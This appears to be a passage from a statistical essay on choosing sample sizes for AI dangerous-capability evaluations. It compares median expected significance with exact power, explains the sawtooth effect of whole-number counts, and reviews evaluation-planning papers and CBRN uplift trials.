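Canonero and Cowan still define sensitivity as the median significance, for the reason that Cowan and colleagues gave in 2010. They cite Bhattiprolu and colleagues' paper only as one of several that have used their formula, and don't reply to its objection. They set out to improve the accuracy of the Asimov estimate when only a few events are expected.

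That estimate combines two approximations. It replaces the median of many results with the result for the average count, and it replaces the exact significance of that count with $\sqrt{q_0}$. Canonero and Cowan correct only the second. With $r = \sqrt{q_0}$, they use a refinement by the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen,

$$r^{*} = r + \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{u}{r}, \qquad u = \sqrt{n}\,\ln\frac{n}{b},$$

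which follows a normal distribution more closely than $r$ does when counts are small. They also evaluate it at $n - \tfrac12$ instead of $n$. The p-value includes the whole probability of the observed count, whereas a smooth approximation includes only about half of it (the "mid p-value"), and moving down by half a count makes up the difference.

Neither correction works well alone. For five events over a background of 1, the exact significance is 2.68 and the uncorrected formula gives 2.85. Barndorff-Nielsen's correction alone raises this to 2.93, further from the exact value, and the half-count shift alone lowers it too far, to 2.56. Together they give 2.64. For larger signals or backgrounds, the corrected curve stays near the centres of the median's steps, and Canonero and Cowan report better agreement with simulation across the range of backgrounds they plot.

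The true median still has steps. Between 1,000 and 1,100 prompts it falls from 2.68 to 2.55, while the corrected curve, which is meant to estimate it, rises from 2.64 to 2.79. A planner who follows the curve will sensibly prefer the larger evaluation, but only because the curve misses the fall in the median that concerns the critics. The half-count shift also has no unique equivalent when the background comes from a second count, so Canonero and Cowan leave it out in that case.

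At every sample size in the table above, their corrected value is only about 0.04 below the exact Asimov significance, so both sides would give a planner almost the same number. Canonero and Cowan regard that number as an estimate of the median, while Bhattiprolu and colleagues regard it as a measure that should replace the median. The critics' description is more accurate because the curve has a property that the median lacks. But the defenders can fairly say that the sawtooth is unlikely to mislead anyone who already plans with a smooth formula.

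### Starting from the chance of a discovery

Punzi objected to expected significance for a different reason, which applies to both the median and the Asimov versions. An expected number of standard deviations "tells you little about how likely it is" that the experiment will observe the signal. He proposed fixing that probability first, then finding which signals the experiment would observe with at least that probability.

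The physicist chooses a significance level $\alpha$ for claiming a discovery and a confidence level CL for the limits to be set if there is none. The experiment counts as sensitive to a signal if

$$1 - \beta_\alpha > \text{CL},$$

where $1-\beta_\alpha$ is the power of the discovery test for that signal. Punzi points out that this one condition has two consequences. If such a signal exists, the experiment will discover it with a probability of at least CL. If the experiment makes no discovery, its limits will exclude every signal that meets the condition. For these signals an inconclusive result is impossible.

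With $\alpha$ at 5% and CL at 95%, a test of 1,000 prompts is not sensitive to a dangerous rate of 0.5%, because its power is only 74%. The chance of recording at least four events, the critical count, reaches 95% when the expected count is 7.75, or a rate of about 0.78%. A team that records three events or fewer can therefore rule out rates of 0.78% or more, but three events would not rule out 0.5%.

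Punzi also gives an approximate formula for the smallest signal that qualifies. By the normal approximation, the critical count lies $z_\alpha\sqrt{b}$ above the background, where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $\alpha$. The expected count has to lie a further $z_\beta$ of its own standard deviations above that, so

$$S_{\min} = z_\alpha\sqrt{b} + z_\beta\sqrt{b+S_{\min}}.$$

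If both numbers equal $z$, the solution is $S_{\min} = z^2 + 2z\sqrt{b}$. For the running example, this gives 6.0 extra events, while the exact answer is 6.75. Punzi considers such an approximation good enough for choosing between experimental designs and sees no need to account for whole-number counts for that purpose.

Dividing by the share $\varepsilon$ of signal events that the experiment keeps gives a simple rule for choosing selection criteria, which is to maximize

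$$\frac{\varepsilon}{z/2+\sqrt{b}}.$$

Evaluators could use the same rule to set a grader's threshold without guessing how dangerous the model is. A grader that catches every dangerous response, with one expected false alarm, scores 0.55. A stricter grader that catches 80%, with 0.25 expected false alarms, scores 0.60, so it is the better choice under this rule.

*Punzi-loss* (2021), a paper on training classifiers for particle searches, describes the criterion as widely used. Punzi (2020) extends it to several channels in *Sensitivity optimization of multichannel searches for new signals*. Vischia reports that some frequentist statisticians object to the arbitrary choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Expected significance avoids that choice, but only by leaving the required chance of success unstated or, if the median is used, fixing it at one half.

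Physicists who look for neutrinoless double-beta decay, a hypothetical process in which a nucleus emits two electrons and no neutrinos, explicitly state the 50% probability of reaching their target significance. They often expect a background of about one event or less. *The Exposure-Background Duality in the Searches of Neutrinoless Double Beta Decay* (2019) gives the usual goal as a significance of 3 with 50% probability. *Statistical research on determining sensitivity of neutrinoless double beta decays* (2024) expresses the same kind of goal as a condition on the median of the test statistic.

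The duality paper finds that the signal must be 6.7 times as strong with a background of 1 as with almost none, because events come in whole numbers. With almost no background, one event is enough, and an expected signal of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ gives an even chance of seeing at least one. With a background of 1, six events are needed. An expected count of 5.67 gives an even chance of at least six, so the signal has to supply 4.67.

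Agostini and colleagues get a lower figure for the same background. They smooth the jumps by using the incomplete gamma function to extend the Poisson distribution to fractional counts, so the critical count no longer has to be a whole number. With a background of 1, their definition requires only about 3.84 signal events. By that definition, the running example, with $s = 4$, would have a better than even chance of reaching a significance of 3, but its actual chance of recording the six or more events needed is 38%.

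*Toward the discovery of matter creation with neutrinoless double-beta decay* (2022), a review of the field, uses the same smoothing and defends it because real analyses don't simply count events. They weight each event by how closely it resembles the signal, so the totals can be fractional. The review also acknowledges, citing Bhattiprolu and colleagues, that median sensitivity can mislead people who use it to compare experiments. In the review's own example, once the background is low enough for one event to count as a discovery, making the detector cleaner no longer improves the forecast. An evaluation that marks each response as dangerous or not has no weights to smooth its total, so the 38% figure for the 1,000 prompts still applies.

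## Does ordinary statistical power fall in the same way?

Power falls too. In the running example, a team that sends 818 prompts has 77.6% power to detect the dangerous rate of 0.5%, but a team that sends 819 has 58.5%. As with the sawtooth in the median, the drop occurs because events come in whole numbers, but here the critical count changes rather than the median count.

### The median as a power calculation

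Power and the median expected p-value are tied together by a simple rule: the median is at or below alpha exactly when power at alpha is at least 50%. To prove it, write $G(x)$ for the probability, at the dangerous rate, that the p-value comes out at $x$ or lower. Power at alpha is then $G(\alpha)$, and the median expected p-value $m$ is the smallest $x$ at which $G$ reaches one half. Since $G$ never decreases,

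$$G(\alpha)\ge\tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; m\le\alpha,$$

$$m\le\alpha \;\Rightarrow\; G(\alpha)\ge G(m)\ge\tfrac12.$$

In the first line, $G$ is at least one half at alpha, so the smallest value at which this is true can't be larger than alpha. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it holds for whole-number counts as well as continuous measurements.

Some physicists use the rule to define sensitivity. *Statistical research on determining sensitivity of neutrinoless double beta decays* defines discovery sensitivity as the signal strength at which the test has a power of 0.5, and defines exclusion sensitivity the same way with the hypotheses swapped. Medical statisticians would consider that power low. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, says that trials generally use a power of 80% or more, and points out that even 80% leaves a one-in-five chance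 of rejecting a treatment that works.

Other power targets correspond to other percentiles of the p-value distribution. Replacing one half with 0.8 in the proof shows that power is at least 80% exactly when the 80th percentile of the p-values is at or below alpha. With 1,000 prompts at the dangerous rate, 88% of repetitions record at least three events but only 74% record at least four. The 80th percentile is therefore the p-value for three events, 0.080. This is above 0.05, so power is below 80%.

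A search needs a much larger expected signal for a 90% chance of discovery than for an even chance. *The Exposure-Background Duality in the Searches of Neutrinoless Double Beta Decay* plots both requirements. With an expected background of one event and a required $Z$ of 3, an even chance takes 4.67 expected signal events, and a 90% chance takes 8.27.

The conversion also works in the other direction, from power to median p-value. *The Behavior of the P-Value When the Alternative Hypothesis is True* (Hung, O'Neill and colleagues, 1997) tabulates the distribution of p-values for normally distributed test statistics. A study with 80% power at the 5% level has a median p-value of about 0.006, yet one repetition in ten gives a p-value above 0.11. So a team that aims for a median expected p-value of 0.05 has planned a much weaker study than one that aims for 80% power, even though "we expect p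 = 0.05" might sound like a pass.

### Why the 819th prompt costs 19 points

At 818 prompts, the baseline alone has a 4.996% chance of producing three or more events, so three events are significant at the 5% level. At 819 prompts, that chance rises to 5.01%, so significance requires four events.

An evaluation that records exactly three events is significant under the smaller plan but not under the larger one. At the dangerous rate, about 19% of evaluations record exactly three events, which accounts for the entire drop in power. Power then rises slowly with each added prompt, because the model has another chance to produce an event while the critical count stays at four. At 1,000 prompts power is only 73.6%, and the team needs 1,061 prompts to exceed the power it had with 818.

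The table gives the exact binomial results on either side of three steps, with 1,000 prompts for comparison.

| Prompts | Critical count | Actual false-alarm probability | Power | Median expected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | 2 | 5.0% | 53.0% | 0.0498 |
| 356 | 3 | 0.6% | 26.4% | 0.0501 |
| 818 | 3 | 5.0% | 77.6% | 0.0097 |
| 819 | 4 | 1.0% | 58.5% | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 73.6% | 0.0036 |
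| 1,367 | 4 | 5.0% | 91.0% | 0.0005 |
| 1,368 | 5 | 1.3% | 81.3% | 0.0005 |

Ordinary power can also fall as the sample grows. Chernick and Liu described this for exact tests of a single proportion in their 2002 paper *The saw-toothed behavior of power versus sample size and software solutions*. The manual for the statistics package SAS cites them and gives the example of an airline that wants to show that late arrivals have fallen from 30% of flights to 20% under a new scheduling system. The exact test has 80.4% power with 119 flights, 76.2% with 122, and 81.2% with 123. Power stays above 80% only from 130 flights onward.

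In the airline example, power rises suddenly and falls gradually as the number of flights grows, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table. The airline's result is significant when the count of late flights is low (27 or fewer out of 119). Extra flights bring extra late arrivals, so power falls while the limit is fixed and recovers when the limit goes up by one. In a detection evaluation a high count is significant, so extra prompts raise power until the critical count goes up. When SAS reverses the airline example, its power curve also climbs gradually and drops sharply.

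SAS also points out that the steps stay in the same place when the assumed true rate changes. The critical count depends only on the baseline rate, the number of prompts and alpha. With a baseline of 0.1%, power drops at the 819th prompt whether the model is dangerous 0.3% or 2% of the time, though the size of the drop differs. Changing the baseline rate does move the steps.

### Power climbs and drops, the median sinks and jumps

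Both sawtooths come from the same two lists of probabilities. For each possible count $k$, let $p_k$ be the chance of at least $k$ events at the baseline rate and $w_k$ the same chance at the dangerous rate. An extra prompt raises both $p_k$ and $w_k$ for every $k \geq 1$. The rise in $w_k$ is the benefit of a larger evaluation, because a dangerous model becomes more likely to reach any given count, but the rise in $p_k$ makes that count weaker evidence.

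Power is the value of $w_k$ at the critical count, the smallest $k$ for which $p_k$ is at or below alpha. The median expected p-value is the value of $p_k$ at the median count, the largest $k$ for which $w_k$ is at least one half. Each added prompt raises both $w_k$ and $p_k$ at a fixed $k$. Power therefore climbs until $p_k$ at the critical count exceeds alpha, then drops because the critical count increases. Median significance instead falls as $p_k$ rises at the median count, then jumps up when the next $w_k$ reaches one half and the median count increases.

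A larger plan can therefore improve one measure while worsening the other. Going from 1,000 prompts to 1,100 worsens the median expected p-value, as the earlier tables showed, but raises power from 73.6% to 79.9%. Adding the 934th prompt (the 935th under the Poisson approximation) improves the median p-value by a factor of five but raises power by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At the 819th prompt, power drops sharply while the median p-value only moves from 0.0097 to 0.0098.

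Power's teeth are also wider than the median's, which are about 200 prompts wide. The critical count depends on the baseline rate, which is one-fifth of the dangerous rate, so it rises more slowly. It stays at three for 463 prompts, from 356 to 818, and at four for the next 549.

The two measures have to agree at the 356th prompt, because power crosses 50% there. The median count is two with either 355 or 356 prompts, but the p-value for two events rises from 0.0498 to 0.0501, so the median expected p-value moves from just under alpha to just over it. Power falls from 53.0% to 26.4% and does not return to 50% until about 535 prompts, where the median count rises from two to three and the median expected p-value falls from about 0.10 to about 0.017.

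This weakens one part of the case against the median. Bhattiprolu and colleagues call the median flawed because it can project lower sensitivity for an experiment that takes more data. Exact power can do the same, so switching to it does not avoid the problem. In this example, adding one prompt lowers exact power by 19 points.

### What the larger evaluation can still do

As with the median, adding prompts never reduces the information in an evaluation, even if a particular summary of it falls. The team can decide in advance to leave the 819th response out of the count, which restores the critical count of three and 77.6% power.

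Power appears to fall because the test has become stricter. At 818 prompts, a critical count of three would falsely flag about 50 in every 1,000 harmless models. At 819, the critical count rises to four and would falsely flag about 10. The stricter test also detects fewer dangerous models, 585 in every 1,000 instead of 776. A power curve shows only the drop in detections, not the drop in false alarms. SAS gives the same explanation for the airline example, where the actual false-alarm probability falls from 4.8% at 119 flights to 3.3% at 122. The power lost to the lower false-alarm rate can exceed the power gained from the extra flights.

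Power would not fall if the test could use the full 5% false-alarm rate at every sample size. A randomized test can do this. At 819 prompts, it would always count four or more events as significant, and would count exactly three as significant with a probability of 99.7%. The false-alarm probability is then exactly 5%, and power is 77.6%, very slightly higher than with the same kind of test at 818 prompts. Few people would want a decision about a model's release to depend on a random draw, but the calculation confirms that the stricter threshold caused the 19-point drop in power.

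Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, recommend this kind of randomized p-value for permutation tests, for researchers willing to use one. A permutation test compares two groups by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one. They prove that power falls infinitely often as the number of shuffles grows. The critical count here is a limit on how many shuffles may reach the real difference, and it has to be a whole number. At the 5% level, power peaks at 19 shuffles, 39, 59 and so on, so the popular choices of 100 and 1,000 are each one past a peak.

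The loss is small. By Cha and colleagues' bound, one extra shuffle can lower power by at most about 0.9 percentage points at 100 shuffles, or 0.3 at 1,000. But evaluators who grade responses on a continuous scale can still see power rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern, because the number of shuffles is always a whole number. Cha and colleagues add that this doesn't make more shuffles bad, since a larger number makes the p-value more stable.

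The drop in power at 819 prompts does matter, though, to a team that has committed to adding safeguards only when the result is significant at 5%. Under that rule, a dangerous model is more likely to get through with 819 prompts than with 818. Power is the right measure for that team, but it should also look at the false-alarm probability, because three events in 819 prompts are almost exactly as strong evidence as three in 818, even though only the result from 818 is significant at 5%.

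### The usual formula has no steps

Many planners will never see this sawtooth, because they calculate sample sizes with a formula based on the normal distribution. Write $r_0$ for the baseline rate and $r_1$ for the dangerous rate. The formula follows the same steps as Punzi's for the smallest detectable signal, but solves for the number of trials:

$$n \approx \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{r_0(1-r_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1)}\right)^2}{(r_1-r_0)^2}.$$

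For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$. The running example then gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645\times 0.0316 + 0.842\times 0.0705)^2}{0.004^2} \approx 775.$$

With 775 prompts, the exact test has about 74% power. The formula overstates power mainly because it uses a fractional critical count. The baseline's expected count is 0.775 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the formula sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations higher, at 2.2 events. Actual counts are whole numbers, and two events are not enough for significance, so the exact test requires three. It needs 1,102 prompts to reach 80% power, 42% more than the formula gives.

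If a team adds a 10% margin to the 775 prompts and sends 853, it crosses the step at 819 and its power falls to 62%. The 78 extra prompts make the team less likely to flag a dangerous model than if it had added no margin. The formula doesn't show this drop because its power curve rises smoothly with sample size.

The formula works much better for common events. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, compare it with exact calculations for nine pairs of rates, with baselines from 30% to 90%. For one-sided tests, the two sample sizes are within about 10% of each other for every pair, for example 572 and 584 for distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 35%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng still call the approximation unsatisfactory in some situations and suggest using it as a starting point for an exact search.

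The problem in the running example also occurs in small clinical trials. A'Hern considers a cancer drug that would be worth pursuing if it shrank tumours in 20% of patients and useless if it did so in 5%. A standard method based on the normal approximation gives 34 patients for 90% power. With 34 patients and the best available threshold, five successes, the exact power is 84% and the actual false-alarm probability is 3%. An exact design with the same threshold requires 38 patients to reach 90% power. The same numbers could describe a test of an AI agent whose predecessor succeeded in 5% of its runs.

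Correcting the approximation for whole numbers helps, but the corrected formula can still give a sample size just short of a jump in power. In the airline example, SAS's corrected formula gives 129 flights and a power of 80.1%. The exact power is 79.4% at 129 flights and 83.8% at 130.

### How large is the drop?

When the critical count goes from $c$ to $c+1$, power loses the probability of recording exactly $c$ events at the dangerous rate, apart from the tiny gain that comes from the extra prompt. With a reasonably large expected count $\mu$, the normal distribution gives a simple estimate of that probability:

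$$\text{drop} \approx \frac{\phi(z_\beta)}{\sqrt{\mu}} \approx \frac{0.28}{\sqrt{\mu}} \quad\text{at 80\% power},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The critical count lies $z_\beta$ standard deviations below the expected count, and each whole number takes up $1/\sqrt{\mu}$ of a standard deviation. The table applies the rule to three evaluations with about 80% power.

| Expected events, dangerous rate | Expected events, baseline alone | Approximate drop at a step |
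|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.5 | 6 points |
| 100 | 77 | 3 points |
| 400 | 352 | 1.4 points |

The constant depends on the power, and is 0.40 at 50% power and 0.18 at 90%. It is highest at 50% because the critical count is then near the centre of the distribution, where a single count has the most probability. At the step from 818 to 819 prompts, the expected count is 4.1, so the rule gives a drop of about 14 points. This is less than the true drop of 19 points because power falls from 78% to 59%, a range where the constant is higher than 0.28, and because four events are too few for a normal approximation to be accurate.

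The square root applies to the number of events, so using many prompts doesn't prevent a drop in power if the events are rare enough. With a baseline of 0.001% and a dangerous rate of 0.005%, the same 19-point drop occurs near 82,000 prompts, because the Poisson probabilities depend only on the expected counts.

The drop is large when the dangerous rate is several times the baseline, as in the running example, because a handful of events is then enough for 80% power. When the two rates are close together, the evaluation needs hundreds of events and the steps hardly matter. In the third row of the table, the dangerous rate is only 14% above the baseline, and the remaining drop of 1.4 points is unlikely to matter in practice.

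At that size, other errors have much larger effects. In the evaluation with 100 expected events, a step lowers power by 3 points, but power falls by about 16 points if the true dangerous rate is 5% lower than the team assumed, which would mean 95 expected events. Power is similarly sensitive in the airline example. With 119 flights, it is about 92% if the new late-arrival rate is 18% and about 62% if the rate is 22%, and a scheduler would find it hard to predict the rate that closely.

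When few events are expected, the sawtooth can make a reasonable and common planning rule fail. The rule is to take the smallest sample size at which exact power reaches the target. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses it, with a target of 95%, to test whether a language model complies with fewer than 40% of misspelled or translated requests. In this test, as with late flights, low counts are significant, so the smallest adequate size tends to lie on a peak, and adding one request can bring power back below the target.

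*KinyaMed* (2026), which sets the size of an evaluation set for a language model, guards against such "lucky" sizes by requiring power to reach 80% at the chosen size and at each of the next nine. This works well for its tests of accuracy and recall, where the tolerated error rates are 18% and 9% and each tooth is only about 6 to 13 items wide. It works less well for a third calculation, which concerns a rare event. In that calculation, 368 items suffice if none of them produces the event, which implies a limit of about 1% on its rate. The teeth are then well over 100 items wide, so all ten sizes can lie on the same tooth.

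The same check would fail for rare events. Suppose a team with the running example's rates wants 90% power. The exact test first reaches 90% at 1,335 prompts and stays at or above it for the next nine sizes and the 23 after those. At 1,368 prompts power falls to 81%, and it doesn't return to 90% until 1,597. The team gets the power it planned for if it runs exactly 1,335 prompts, but rounding up to 1,400 to be safe lowers power to about 83%. The team would discover this only by calculating the exact curve well beyond its chosen size.

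## How are dangerous-capability evaluations sized today?

In six papers on planning AI evaluations, the methods for choosing sample size mostly use power, usually calculated with a smooth formula, and none uses the median expected p-value. The papers did not come from a systematic search, and laboratories may use other methods in private. If the median expected p-value is not used elsewhere either, the physicists' objection affects AI evaluations only through the similar sawtooth pattern in power, mainly where few events are expected.

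### Comparing models on a benchmark

Laboratories often describe a new model by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic, for example, writes in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) that Claude Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) popularized a formula for how many questions such a comparison needs.

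Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If both models answer the same questions, the number required is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in average score that the evaluation should detect, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers sampled from each model per question. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much a model's score varies between answers to the same question, while $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models varies from one question to the next. The derivation follows the same steps as Punzi's for the smallest detectable signal. (Miller's test is two-sided, hence $\alpha/2$.)

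If the number of questions is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference the evaluation would detect with the chosen power. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and 80% power, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6, because extra answers don't affect $\omega^2$.

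Miller makes a small slip in the example by setting $\omega^2$ to 1/9, when the variances and correlation he assumes give 1/12. With that value, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. The slip also affects his advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which he bases on needing 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The corrected figure is 727.

Miller's approach has spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 13.2-to-7.5 example and recommends a power analysis before commissioning an evaluation. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates confidence intervals and significance tests from an evaluation's raw results, and credits Miller with adapting the statistics. In its analysis of a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for multiple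 comparisons.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so DROP would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision the simple formula predicts. The same problem arises when testers write many dangerous prompts as variations on one template. Miller also gives a version of the formula for grouped questions.

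Miller's method also assumes a sample large enough for averages to be roughly normally distributed, and ten attempts at a simulated cyber-attack are too few. In the AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and the runner-up in none. Miller's standard error for a success rate, $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, is 0.145 for Mythos Preview and zero for the runner-up, even though ten failures don't prove that a model can never succeed. The difference between the two is then 2.07 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, gives 0.21.

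Suppose a team doesn't know the baseline rate in the running example and measures it by sending the same prompts to an older model. The older model produces events at a rate of 0.1% and the newer one at 0.5%. If the two models' events are unrelated, the formula gives 2,309 prompts per model for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. That is about three times the 775 that the normal formula gave for a known baseline. With events this rare, the team can expect about 2 from the older model and 12 from the newer one.

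An exact test of this comparison calculates how often chance alone would divide the events this unevenly between the models. Its power is about 76%, a little below the target, but power rises smoothly as the team adds prompts. The critical count now depends on the total number of events from both models, which varies between repetitions, and averaging over the possible totals smooths out the steps. Canonero and Cowan's simulations showed a weaker form of this effect when physicists estimate the background from a second count. Measuring the baseline therefore avoids the sawtooth but requires many more prompts.

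### When the formula gives a small sample

The normal approximation can fail badly when it prescribes a small test. The clearest evidence comes from Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, who study audits of whether a model saw some of a benchmark's items during training. These audits don't measure dangerous capabilities, but they raise a similar planning problem, because only a fraction $f$ of the items carries the signal. The textbook sample size is

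$$m \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{f\,e}\right)^2,$$

where $e$ is the gap in average score between items that the model has seen and items that it hasn't, in standard deviations of the unseen items' scores. If the model has seen a fifth of the items and $e$ is 4.6, the formula gives a sample of only eight items.

For each pairing of a language model and a text collection, Shihab and colleagues estimated $e$ from one set of data, calculated the sample size for 80% power, and then measured the power on separate data. Nine pairs passed their main check that the seen and unseen texts were otherwise alike. In all nine, the formula's sample size gave power below the 80% target, ranging from 1% to 74%. That sample size was typically about 60% of what was needed.

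Shihab and colleagues blame the conversion of $e$ into a sample size, because the estimates of $e$ had carried over well between data sets in an earlier round of the same work. They suspect that scores are far from normally distributed in small samples and that the significance test was too strict, since its false-alarm rate in that round was at most 1.3% instead of 5%. They list discreteness as another possible cause but didn't test the causes separately.

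Whole-number steps probably had only a small effect, because the scores were continuous and the test shuffled the data 199 times, one of the peaks in the sawtooth that Cha and colleagues found for permutation tests. The study is therefore good evidence against using normal formulas for small samples, but weak evidence that the sawtooth causes problems in practice.

To remedy this, Shihab and colleagues simulated the test that the auditor would run. They drew artificial audits of different sizes from their calibration data, ran the real significance test on each, and chose a size with enough power. They then checked that size on held-back data and tried samples 1.5 and 2 times as large if it fell short. For eight of the nine pairs, the resulting sizes gave between 78.5% and 92% power and were up to twice as large as necessary. For the ninth, the method produced no sample size, whereas the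 textbook formula had given 22 items, which yielded 1% power.

For a simple count of rare events, planners can do the same without simulation by adding up exact binomial probabilities. With either method, they have to check sample sizes beyond the first one that reaches the target, because a slightly larger sample may miss it.

### Human uplift trials

Sample size gets more attention in advice on uplift trials than in many of the trials themselves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that these studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. It recommends at least 95% power, at a 5% significance level, for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The effect is a ratio,

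$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}},$$

and the suggested threshold is $U \geq 5$, which happens to be the ratio of rates in the running example.

By the normal formula, a one-sided test requires 75% more participants for 95% power than for 80%. If 5% of people succeed without the model, $U = 5$ means that 25% succeed with it, and 95% power requires about 64 people per group. We would then expect about 3 successes without the model and 16 with it. In the running example, the exact test first reaches 95% power at about 1,830 prompts, but power falls to about 93% near 1,970 prompts, when the critical count rises from five to six.

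Because successes come in whole numbers, the ratio $U$ can also mislead. When nobody succeeds without the model, $U$ is infinite, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But if 5% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of ten has a 60% chance of having no successes. If it has none, a single success with the model makes the observed $U$ infinite, even if the model added nothing. As in the physicists' zero-background case, the problem comes from treating an observed or assumed zero as certain.

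Many trials have been about that small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organization RAND. The table gives the sizes and statistical methods of the main human trials in that comparison.

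| Trial | Participants | Statistical methods |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning biological attacks, 2024 | 15 teams | t-tests |
| OpenAI, biology, 2024 | 100 | Several, including an exact test of success rates |
| Anthropic, mixed CBRN tasks, 2024 | 30 | Not specified |
| Anthropic, biology laboratory, 2025 | 8 | None reported |
| Pilot in a biology laboratory, 2025 | 10 | Pass or fail, descriptive only |
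| Anthropic, mainly biology, 2025 | 8–10 per condition | Uplift ratios |
| Biology tasks on a computer, 2026 | 57 | Mixed-effects models |
| Gupta and colleagues, CBRN, 2026 | 527 | Rank tests with correction |

The laboratory trial with 153 novices is also in their list and did have a power calculation. Gupta and colleagues give none for their own study, though it is the largest. In each of the four CBRN domains, they divided non-experts into three groups of roughly 45. The first group planned an attack with only public tools, then revised the plan with the model on another day. The second group had only public tools, and the third had the model from the start. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

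In their tests of an Amazon model, Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement in the average score as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan with the model and for people who revised one with it. Only the radiological domain met the criterion, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model.

The 10% rule limits power however large the trial is. If the true rise is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed average will fall short of that about half the time. For any single measure, power at the smallest effect that counts as material is therefore at most about 50%, the same chance that a median forecast describes. The rule partly makes up for this by allowing any of several measures to qualify. A team that wanted 95% power for a 10% rise would have to set the cut-off for the observed average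 below 10%.

The two papers also disagree about correcting for multiple comparisons. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that this can hide real risks and recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. The choice can matter more than any whole-number effect in a trial of this size. With 20 comparisons, a two-sided test that had 80% power at the 5% level has about 41% after correction. For a decision about safeguards, reporting both seems better to me, because the correction protects against false positives, which are the less serious error here.

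Laboratories' public commitments don't specify how large an evaluation should be. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* quotes OpenAI's promise to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic's to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy CBRN weapons. Neither phrase gives the numerical effect size that a power calculation needs. Gupta and colleagues compare the safety frameworks of five developers with guidance from the US standards institute NIST. Their comparison covers matters such as the type of attacker and the meaning of uplift, but not sample size.

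The choice of outcome also affects how much it matters that results come in whole numbers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two biological uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card's risk evaluations, reports that participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. An average over several participants can change in small steps. The scenario trial's reported result was a count of zero, since experts judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. One such plan would have changed the result.

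Outsiders would struggle to check how evaluators chose their sample sizes. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the sampling temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result. These are general benchmarks and the missing details are not sample sizes, but a power calculation for repeated sampling depends on how the model generates its answers, including the temperature.

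### Forecasting rare behaviour without counting it

Evaluators can measure how close each prompt comes to producing an event instead of counting events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. This probability is informative even though an ordinary test of the prompt would almost always record no event.

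Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go. They convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values implies that the highest scores follow one of three patterns. In the one that Jones and colleagues assume, if $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then

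$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n+b}{a},$$

with $a$ negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to a much larger $n$.

If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.00001, then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a reduction of one-sixth. The straight line implies that $-\ln p$ falls by the same fraction with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore $-\ln p = 8.0$, or a probability of about 0.0003.

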